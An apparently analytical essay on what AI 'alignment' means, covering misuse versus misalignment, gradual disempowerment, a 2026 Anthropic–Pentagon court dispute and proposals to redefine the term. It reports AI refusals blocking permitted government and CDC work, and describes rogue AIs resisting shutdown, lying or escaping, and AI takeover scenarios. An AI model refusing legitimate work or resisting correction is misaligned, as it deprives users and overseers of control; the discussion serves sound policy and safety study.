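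### Whether better alignment makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a superintelligence. A misaligned one may disempower humanity, since power is useful for almost any goal, while whoever controls an aligned one could use it to dominate everyone else. A dictator can't carry out a long and careful plan with an AI that keeps pursuing something else, so a successful coup seems to require alignment.

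Other philosophers have treated it as true by definition that reducing the risk of misalignment increases the risk of misuse, since they take a fully aligned AI to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, arguing that the effect on misuse depends on who the AI is aligned with. If it serves one group's goals, only people outside that group are left unprotected. If the group includes every being whose interests count morally, nobody is left unprotected. They therefore think that researchers could in principle reduce misalignment risk without increasing misuse risk.

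How long alignment lasts also matters. An AI is statically aligned with a group if its goals match the group's current goals, and dynamically aligned if they continue to match when the group changes its mind. Suppose an army installs an AI whose fixed goal is to defend the constitution, and the general who uses it shares that goal at the time. If he later decides to seize power, a statically aligned AI will not follow him, but a dynamically aligned one will. The static AI makes the coup harder, but if the army chose the wrong goal, it could not easily correct the mistake. Dynamic alignment is closer to what Christiano describes. Corrigibility has the same drawback as dynamic alignment, since an AI that lets people correct its goals also lets the wrong people change them.

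Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then look at the techniques developers use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, another AI makes the comparisons. In representation engineering, researchers change the model's internal activity directly, which can make it more or less honest. All of these techniques can also be used for harmful purposes. The researchers who developed constitutional AI acknowledged that it makes it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, including harmful models. A small amount of further training can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

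How much someone can exploit this depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can talk to it can try to trick it. Customers with the developer's permission to retrain it can do more, and anyone with a copy of its weights can change it however they like. The developers have this access from the start, and a government that controls them may have it too. This makes the coup scenario worse than ordinary misuse, because the people best placed to carry it out can train an AI without safeguards instead of having to get past them.

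Companies also use the same techniques to make models refuse. This is a good reply to the simple version of the argument, since a model that has thoroughly learned not to help with a coup is both aligned with a decent developer and hard to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that a very capable AI with the goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed. But they think developers may only partly succeed in building one, producing an AI that follows instructions well enough to be useful to a criminal but doesn't reliably recognise one. Anthropic's threat report describes Claude in roughly this way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also expect customers to prefer obedient assistants.

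The plotters may not know whether their AI is loyal or secretly misaligned. One reader of the coup report pointed out that they would have to trust AIs to seize power on their behalf, and could not easily use people to keep the AIs in check. If the AIs are misaligned, the AIs end up in control of the country. Poor alignment therefore doesn't protect against ambitious people who believe their AI is loyal, and a failed attempt at misuse might end in the AI takeover that alignment research is supposed to prevent. An AI also doesn't need to be reliable to help with a single catastrophic act, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit. The trade-off between misalignment and misuse is strongest for long plans that depend on an AI's continued obedience.

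Even where the trade-off is real, it doesn't necessarily mean people should do less alignment research. Suppose, with invented figures, that without this research there is a 30% chance that AI takes over and a 2% chance that people use AI to do so, or 32% in total. If the research cuts the risk of AI takeover to 5% but raises the risk of human takeover to 15%, the total falls to 20%. If it instead raises the risk of human takeover to 30%, the total rises to 35%. Whether the research reduces the total risk depends on the size of each effect and on whether anyone works on the risk of human takeover in the meantime.

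Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend measures that reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse. Governments could slow the race between developers, require independent risk assessments before a company releases a model, and make companies liable for harm. Companies could check who their customers are. Few of these measures seem to reduce one risk at the expense of the other. Letting anyone download a model is an exception, because it gives criminals access but also helps independent safety researchers and stops a few companies from keeping all the power. If governments took these measures first, alignment research would be much less likely to leave people worse off.

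### Keeping a share of the future

In the cases discussed so far, a person or an AI has wanted the harm or at least accepted it. But people might also lose control of the future without anyone planning it. Whether aligned AI would prevent this depends partly on whether an idea in Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) holds.

The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy, since an extra mark on the board never hurts, and both players would win, which is impossible. Christiano similarly assumes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much.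 Their influence would also be flexible, meaning that they could decide later what to use it for.

Suppose an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and people have the other 99%. Suppose people also have aligned AIs, which they need to follow the unaligned AI's strategies. The people could form 99 groups, each as rich as the unaligned AI. If every group can copy what that AI does, each should end up with about as much as it does, and people together will keep about 99%.

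Dai noticed that Christiano seemed more interested in making this assumption true than in assuming it. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for arguments that a particular design would turn out acceptably, but agreed that the research goal of making it true needed a better name. Dai also pointed out that people could keep their influence and still not get what they value, so the assumption alone does not guarantee a good future.

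Dai's main objection was that a corrigible AI defers to its user even when the user is mistaken. An unaligned AI can pursue the best long-term plan it can find, but an aligned one may be held back by a user who doesn't understand the plan or doesn't care about the distant future. Christiano answered that the user would not need to give the aligned AI orders as detailed as "start a car company". The user could say something like "make me money" and ask to stay in control of it, and the AI could use everything it knew about how to do that. Dai thought Christiano was relying on a narrow sense of what the user wants when he argued that the AI was safe, and on a broad sense when he argued that it could compete. Christiano said he had always meant what users would want on reflection.

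This clears up the wording but leaves a practical problem. An AI that obeys a user who insists on a foolish investment will fall behind its rivals, but an AI that overrules the user is no longer easy to correct. Christiano shared one of Dai's concerns, that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, and said that this failure belonged in his essay too.

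The assumption can also fail because people have more to lose. One LessWrong commenter invented a game in which two players, here called the people and the AI, compete and may both be ruined. The people value winning at 3, an AI victory at 2 and ruin at 0. The AI values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. The people move first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives them a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining everyone. If they pass, the AI gets the same choice, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

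If its turn comes, the AI will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it and passing is worth only 1.5. The people know this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to them. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so they surrender. They have the same moves as the AI and even move first, but the AI's threat works because the AI minds ruin no more than defeat. Strategy-stealing arguments work only when one side's loss is the other side's gain, which isn't true of a war that could destroy everything.

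### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI does the job its owner gave it. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems could not work without them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work, workers stop being paid, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

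Governments educate people and give them rights partly because they rely on them for taxes and military service. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government living on AI profits would behave the same way. It might also automate its police and army because AIs cost less or because a rival country has done so. That would remove the soldiers who could have refused to join a coup, even though nobody had planned one.

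Culture has had a similar limit, because beliefs that badly harm the people who hold them usually die out along with the communities that adopted them. If AIs also create and spread ideas, an idea could do people great harm and still spread.

People also can't safely rely on one of these systems to correct another. For example, the state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions is not enough.

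The strategy-stealing assumption can hold even if people who live on their wages fall far behind the rich. Suppose one household earns 60 from work and 5 from savings, while a rich household earns 1,000 from investments, about 15 times as much. AI then takes all the jobs, and both households have aligned AIs that invest equally well and triple their returns. The first household's income falls to 15 and the second's rises to 3,000, which is 200 times as much. Each household has kept its share of the world's capital, but the first relied on its labour, and no investment strategy can make up for losing that income.

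In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts this part of the argument but doubts that people as a whole would lose control. Somebody has to own the AIs, so the income from their work goes to human owners. Even if AIs earned wages, governments could tax them heavily. Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading companies and countries could lose their power. If alignment works, they can ask a truthful superintelligence where events are heading, and they are few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. On this view, the process has much the same result as a coup, but nobody plots it.

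Davidson also thinks that leaving decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. And since the process is slow, people could study it as it developed and use AI to help them respond. This is reassuring if people can see the process and want to stop it, but less so if they enjoy its early stages. Davidson himself describes a version in which people come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger.

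A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that formal power is not always real power. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has long had no say in how the government spends it. An AI that serves a government department may likewise be loyal to the department rather than the minister. Another reader answered that English kings did not lose their power quietly, and that one was beheaded. The history therefore looks at least as much like a series of takeovers as a gradual drift.

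Much of this dispute is about what "alignment" means. Davidson argued that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misalignment or leave a few people in charge. The paper's defender agreed that they depend on misalignment if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity would want on reflection, as in Yudkowsky's original plan. But he denied it if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wishes reasonably well. Davidson understood the distinction but still disagreed, because he thought AIs aligned even in this modest sense would greatly reduce the danger. So at least part of the disagreement is about what AI will do, which agreeing on a definition would not settle.

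*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind and notes that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would make this assumption false. Without such a treaty, competition gives each company and government a reason to continue even if they would all prefer to slow down.

Gradual disempowerment is neither misuse nor misalignment as those terms are usually divided. A company that buys an AI clerk wants cheaper paperwork and gets it, so the clerk is intent-aligned, and the company is not trying to weaken any government. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call such risks structural, and official lists of AI risks often list them separately. Kulveit and colleagues instead use "alignment" for economies and states as well as AIs, and measure how well each satisfies what people want.

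The broad definition can be applied here, but the results are strange. Suppose each AI clerk provides 10 units of benefit to its owner and harms nobody until AIs have taken half of a country's office jobs. After that, each additional clerk does 15 units of harm to the public by making the government less dependent on its citizens. The early clerks are outcome-aligned and the later ones are not, even though they all run the same software and do the same work.

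## Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the question of which controller an AI should serve

Whether an obedient AI makes misuse easier depends on whom it obeys. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went to court over a practical version of this problem. The military was using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and neither side wanted the other to have the final say over what Claude could do.

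### Two restrictions in a contract

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

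In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance, for different reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. This is a worry about competence, since Claude might kill the wrong people while trying to do what the Pentagon wanted. On surveillance, Anthropic thought AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. This is mainly a worry about misuse, because the harm would come from Claude doing the job well.

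On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told Amodei that these concerns were understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a "veto power" over the military. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might endanger its systems. Or he might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

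Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

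Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He added that Anthropic wanted a role in approving military decisions. Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had since told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

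### Two courts and two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. Once Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what people ask it. Claude also doesn't change by itself. Anthropic can only train a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

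The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized it in the press. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from someone else.

Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review the other designation, which Hegseth made under a 2018 law on government purchasing. In April that court refused to suspend it while considering the case. The court weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two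 to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his finding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. He also thought Anthropic's lack of a remote switch didn't matter, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever.

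The majority had some evidence that built-in restrictions can interfere with government use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an important operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

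They rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its opinions. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes their reasoning at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Pentagon acted against the company only after Anthropic refused the clause.

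Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulation" alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she read the word to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion. She thought Congress did not mean to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

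The two courts disagreed less about Claude than the results suggest. Lin had to decide, under the narrower law, whether Anthropic was likely to act as a saboteur. The majority applied a different law, which they read as requiring only that Anthropic could limit what Claude does. A developer may be able to do that by deciding how the next model behaves, even if it cannot change the one a customer is running. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

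On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still undecided when he wrote on 20 November. For now the designation stands, and the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

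### Developer, customer, user and state

Suppose an intelligence analyst, the user, asks Claude Gov to profile every resident of an American city, using data that brokers sell legally. The Pentagon, the customer, may or may not want the profiles. Anthropic, the developer, forbids them in its terms. Congress and the courts decide what the law allows, and it may well allow this. Claude can't do what all of them want. Christiano's definition can be used to judge whether Claude is aligned with a particular controller, but not to choose the controller.

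Saying that an AI should serve the state doesn't specify which part of the state, which includes both the Pentagon and the legislators and judges who can overrule it. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause makes the law the only limit on its use of Claude, but the Pentagon initially decides what is lawful.

The two disputed restrictions were also terms of a contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. If Claude Gov had compiled the profiles, the Pentagon would have broken its promise, but Claude might have been perfectly aligned with the analyst. The contract bound the Pentagon rather than Claude, whose training affects whom it serves. The appeals majority had a reason to consider the contract and the training together, since a company that insists on a limit in a contract may later train its model to observe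 it.

The majority saw this continuing influence as a danger. Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He argues that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses of it. A military that depends on an AI cannot easily replace it during a war, and voters cannot remove the head of an AI company as they can a president.

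The Pentagon fears something like the hidden loyalty in the coup scenario, where an army's AI secretly obeys whoever built it. But Anthropic declared its restrictions in writing, so the Pentagon could refuse to buy Claude if it found them intolerable. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May that the Pentagon should have done that, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This argument addresses the complaint about limits Anthropic had already announced. It is weaker against the majority's worry about future versions, although the Pentagon's own testing ought to catch at least some changes.

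Others regard the developer's influence as a safeguard, because a developer can train an AI to refuse to take part in a coup, just as soldiers sometimes refuse. In a January essay, Amodei called for hard limits on AI abuses within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The free-speech group FIRE (2026) told Lin's court that the U.S. Constitution protects Claude's safeguards as design choices.

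This safeguard depends on how trustworthy the developer is. A company that can train its model to refuse unlawful surveillance can also train it to favour the company's friends, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which it has done. But removing the developer's influence leaves the customer in charge, so the AI could still serve the wrong person. If Henderson is right about what the next supplier will do, the ruling moves all military AI towards customer control.

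### How Anthropic and OpenAI rank the people a model serves

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written down whom their models should obey. In January 2026, Anthropic published the current version of the constitution it uses to train Claude. The constitution names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order isn't strict. For example, an operator can limit what Claude does for users but cannot turn Claude against users' basic interests.

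OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a more formal chain of command. OpenAI's most basic rules come first, and nobody who uses the model can override them. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by those of "developers" (the businesses that Anthropic calls operators) and then those of users. Default habits come last, and any of these parties can change them.

The two documents differ more on refusal. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic, as a conscientious objector would. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and never to help anyone take extreme and illegitimate control of society. OpenAI relies more on written rules. Its models must refuse to help with certain serious harms and must not act illegally, but they should not try to enforce law or morality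 on their own initiative. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to do that either, and for now asks it to almost entirely rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission.

Anthropic and OpenAI are closer on human oversight. Both allow a model to decline to act but forbid it to resist the people who oversee it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may object to a correction but must not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape to prevent the correction. OpenAI forbids its models to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

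Anthropic gives its own official decisions the final say on oversight. It doesn't claim any special wisdom. Its reason is that current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, and a Claude that chose a different overseer for itself would be dangerous. If an officer told Claude that it now answered only to the Pentagon, Claude should therefore not simply accept this. But suppose Hegseth had carried out his other threat and used the law to take over decisions about Claude's training. Anthropic's argument from existing law would then point at least partly towards the Pentagon. (The constitution covers Claude models for general use, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so it may not govern a military version in every respect.)

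OpenAI's document also includes one of the two restrictions that the Pentagon rejected, that its models should never be used for mass surveillance. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military, which reportedly included a "safety layer". In a staff memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". The two companies' written principles differed much less than their relations with the Pentagon did.

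### An AI that refuses illegal orders

Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues proposed a different limit on obedience in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design AI agents that obey a broad set of laws and refuse to break them even when their principals order it. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principals but willing to break the law for them. Such agents would be most dangerous in government. O'Keefe and his colleagues also argue that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights.

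A law-following AI would be a serious obstacle to a coup, because the leader would have to make his orders legal before the AI carried them out. It also has an advantage over an AI that follows its developer's ethics, since legislators make the law in public and citizens can vote to change it. The Pentagon could hardly object to such an AI in principle, because it asked only for lawful uses.

But law-following AI would not have resolved the dispute with Anthropic, which was about uses that might be lawful. If the law permits the analyst to profile a whole city, a law-following AI will do it. Anthropic's complaint was that the law did not yet account for what AI can do. A leader who controls the legislature can also legalize a use before ordering it.

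The AI would also need a way to decide what the law is. If it accepts whatever the Pentagon's lawyers tell it, it will rarely refuse an order from the Pentagon. If it relies on its own reading, it will be making legal judgments that nobody gave it the authority to make. Three experienced judges read the 2018 law on the same evidence and split two to one, so honest mistakes would be common in hard cases. The proposal is much more convincing for orders that are plainly illegal, such as arresting the opposition.

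### Whether a refusing AI is misaligned

When Claude refuses the analyst's request, it isn't trying to do what the analyst wants, so it isn't intent-aligned with the analyst on that request. It may still be intent-aligned with someone else, and the test used for the shopper with the apples can help identify who. Each possible controller changes its mind in turn, and the tester watches whether Claude changes its mind too.

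If Claude agrees to compile the profiles once Anthropic approves, it was serving Anthropic when it refused. If it agrees only once the Pentagon's leadership approves, it was serving the Pentagon against one of its employees. If it agrees only once Congress changes the law, it is law-following. If nobody's permission changes its answer, it is acting on its own values or on a fixed rule from its training. Anthropic may have wanted such a rule, but if Claude kept to it after Anthropic changed its mind, Claude would no longer be aligned with Anthropic in Christiano's sense, at least on this point.

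In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government to let the CDC use Claude for its proper work. The CDC hadn't wanted those refusals, and apparently Anthropic hadn't either, so they look like failures of competence.

People who call an AI "misaligned" for refusing, without saying whom it is misaligned with, usually assume that the user or customer is its rightful controller. The broad definition, outcome alignment, avoids this assumption by counting an AI as aligned if running it is a good idea. But it doesn't settle the dispute between Amodei and Hegseth, who disagreed about which version of Claude would be good to run. Amodei thought an unrestricted Claude would be unreliable in autonomous warfare and dangerous to democracy, while Hegseth thought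 a restricted one would endanger American troops.

### Leaving decisions to superintelligent AI

The Pentagon and Anthropic at least agreed that some human institution should be in charge. In November 2026, AI leaders argued over whether people should ever give that role to a superintelligence. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published on 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over decision-making power and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly defended human control, though neither named Anthropic.

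Amodei rejected this account of his views. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting an AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

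Amodei's distinction resembles the one between a Sovereign and a task AI. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions at every junction, but its passengers choose the destination and legislators can ban it. An autonomous weapon is harder to classify. It also carries out a task, and Anthropic's main objection to it in the Pentagon negotiations was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, so Anthropic could later change its mind.

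An AI's reliability would not be enough reason to let it govern, because people who had misjudged it might be unable to take the power back. In its constitution, Anthropic expects to let AI act more independently as trust in it grows, but treats giving AI high-stakes power that people cannot revoke as a separate step. It urges extreme caution about that step and wants to avoid taking it for now, though some of its employees may expect a different answer eventually. An AI with irrevocable power could still be intent-aligned with the people who gave it that power, meaning that it was trying to do what they wanted, but they could not correct it if it stopped.

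## Proposals to divide or redefine the word

Amodei and Hegseth wanted different versions of Claude, and each could have called his version "aligned". Several researchers have tried to prevent this kind of confusion by giving each meaning its own name. Others would keep the word but change what counts as solving the alignment problem.

### Four senses in a grid

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what to call an AI that tries to achieve a person's goals, whether or not the person intends it to. Christiano's definition covers only an AI that tries to do what the person wants the AI to do. One reader couldn't see the difference, since people presumably want their goals achieved. Another explained that an employer may care a great deal about how well her parents are looked after, but she probably doesn't want her employee to look after them.

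Ngo's questions produced a grid with two distinctions, one between trying and succeeding, and the other between what a person wants the AI to do and the person's true goals. This version of the grid uses the example of an AI that keeps the accounts for a shop owner who also worries about her parents.

| | What the owner wants the AI to do | The owner's true goals |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI intends it** | It tries to keep the accounts correctly, but misreads a tax rule and gets them wrong. | Without being asked, it tries to find her parents better care, but chooses a bad nursing home. |
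| **The AI achieves it** | The accounts are correct, although the AI only wants high ratings. | Her parents are well looked after, whatever the AI was trying to do. |

The AI that misreads the tax rule is intent-aligned. Ngo took "outcome alignment" to mean achieving the owner's true goals, so it would apply to the AI whose work leaves her parents well looked after. Another participant used it for the AI that gets the accounts right, distinguishing "intent" from "outcome" only by whether the AI tries or succeeds. This participant treated true goals as a special case, in which someone wants an AI to work out their true goals and pursue them. That describes Yudkowsky's original plan well, but the shop owner has not asked her AI to do this.

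The grid also leaves out whether an AI's effects are good. The person who had brought "outcome alignment" into the discussion defined it as a match between an AI's effects and what is good. Every cell of the grid refers instead to one person's wishes or goals, so an AI that helps a dictator take power and gives him everything he hoped for passes all four tests.

The same person admitted that outcome alignment doesn't distinguish alignment research from work on making AI more capable. They suggested treating research as closer to capability work if it lets an AI achieve things that take more thought, and closer to alignment work if it makes the results more desirable at a given level of difficulty. Getting a train-switching AI to run more trains would be capability work, and getting it to stop when its camera shows a person would be alignment work. Research that helps it recognise a person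 in fog would be some of both.

Other writers have proposed simpler divisions. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* replaces the word with two new ones. "Aimability" means that an AI does what its creator, owner or user intends, for good or ill, and "goalcraft" means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. On this account, almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability. *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment* makes a similar distinction and criticises the common assumption that a powerful AI with goals of its own must share human values and that only weak AI can safely follow one person's wishes. Its author considers shared values better but harder to achieve.

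New words like these would help people say what they mean, but they wouldn't have settled the disagreement between Amodei and Hegseth. Both men wanted an aimable Claude but differed over who should aim it.

### Whether to keep the broad sense

In 2023 the AI safety researcher David Krueger complained that people were using "AI alignment" in three ways. Some meant getting AI systems to do what we want, and some meant getting them to try to do what we want. Others used it as a new name for the whole effort to stop AI from causing human extinction. Krueger wanted to keep the word for the second use, intent alignment. He thought that "getting AI to do what we want" describes most AI research, and that using "alignment" for the whole effort suggests that nothing else can make people safer.

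He doubted that intent alignment would remove even most of the danger. A moderate improvement might mainly increase demand for AI, because people would find it more useful. Even perfect intent alignment might not be enough, since if everybody woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, the world might end by noon. Governments can also reduce the danger through agreements, and researchers can reduce it through technical work other than alignment, such as methods for checking whether an AI is trustworthy.

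Wei Dai answered that the broad sense was older and that people should go back to it, or say "existential safety" where confusion was likely. Krueger cared less about the history than about having good terms from then on. Dai later gave a more practical reason for the broad sense, though by then he thought he had lost the argument. He said it would help AI companies remember that their obligations go beyond building AI that does what people want.

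Christiano repeated his objection that the broad sense has no natural stopping point. He added that most complaints about the word, including Yudkowsky's, are that people apply it too broadly, which an extremely broad definition can't help with.

Bensinger thinks it is more important for researchers to stay focused on the results they want than to have a precise technical concept, which he considers at best a loose proxy for those results. He thinks this focus matters more now that superintelligence seems closer. He also thinks that because the public has begun to take the danger seriously, researchers have less need of a tidy problem to win people over and more need to direct talent to the most important problems.

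Bensinger and Christiano want a definition for different purposes, which conflict only if one word has to serve both. As Bensinger says, someone deciding what to work on needs to keep the final result in mind. Someone comparing two research projects needs to know whether they address the same problem, and Christiano is right that the definition "whatever makes AI turn out well" doesn't help with that.

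Some people would rather replace the word "alignment". *Branding* argues for "AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety" because engineers, politicians and military leaders already know what safety is. The term also covers work that isn't exactly alignment, such as keeping an AI in a sealed environment. Soares prefers "alignment" because "safety" can suggest that a harmless but useless AI would be a success.

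One researcher who uses the term "AGI safety" accepts that, as he uses it, safety has succeeded even if an evil person deliberately uses an obedient AI to kill everyone. He points out that "nuclear weapons safety" likewise does not cover authorised launches.

New labels can also change their meaning. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger recalls a researcher who claimed to do alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. He also thinks the Trump administration and some technology interests have used "AI safety" to dismiss widely held fears by associating them with "wokeness", which has led some people to say "AI security" instead.

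### Getting what people want

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, separates alignment from moral progress. He predicts that if developers learn to make AIs pursue their users' goals, people will mostly use them to consume more. American households spent about 3.1% of their money on gifts and charity in 2019. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, but Barnett sees little sign that wealth has made them highly altruistic.

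Barnett worries most about those who can't buy anything. Many people dislike animal suffering but eat meat anyway, because giving it up would be a sacrifice. If AIs that can suffer turned out to be cheaper to train or more productive, he expects that people would use them despite their suffering. He therefore considers the moral value of solving alignment uncertain and possibly negative, although unaligned AIs might have even worse preferences. Developers could try to build benevolent AIs instead, but he doubts that anyone would buy them, just as employers rarely hire a worker who intends to work for humanity as a whole.

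Dai was less worried about selfishness than about moral and philosophical mistakes. He thought that once everybody was much richer, people might satisfy their selfish desires fairly easily and spend most of their remaining wealth on moral aims. Barnett replied that people are already much richer than they were, but don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. That is some evidence for Barnett's view, though nobody has yet been as rich as the people Dai had in mind.

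Another researcher imagined a library with a book on how to solve each alignment problem, from getting rich with AI to using AI for moral reflection. Barnett predicts that people will borrow the books on getting rich. The researcher also worried that hardly anyone is writing the books on moral reflection. Technical researchers can do more about that shortage than about which books people borrow.

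Barnett says his prediction doesn't depend on how anyone defines alignment. But he still needs a way to say that an AI does what its user wants without implying that this is good, and only the narrow sense of the word provides one.

### Carlsmith's two goals

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines success by what people achieve and leaves open what the AI values. He starts from two goals, which he calls Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, and Benefits means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. But pursuing Benefits can lead people to fail at Safety.

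An AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping from its computers. "Loss of control" here means that AIs go rogue on such a scale, and people are so unable to correct them, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. The AIs need not cooperate or follow a single plan.

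For Carlsmith, people have failed at alignment only if they lose control. They can succeed in several ways:

- They *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent AI agents. They might still gain most of the benefits from other sources, such as narrower AI or enhanced human minds.
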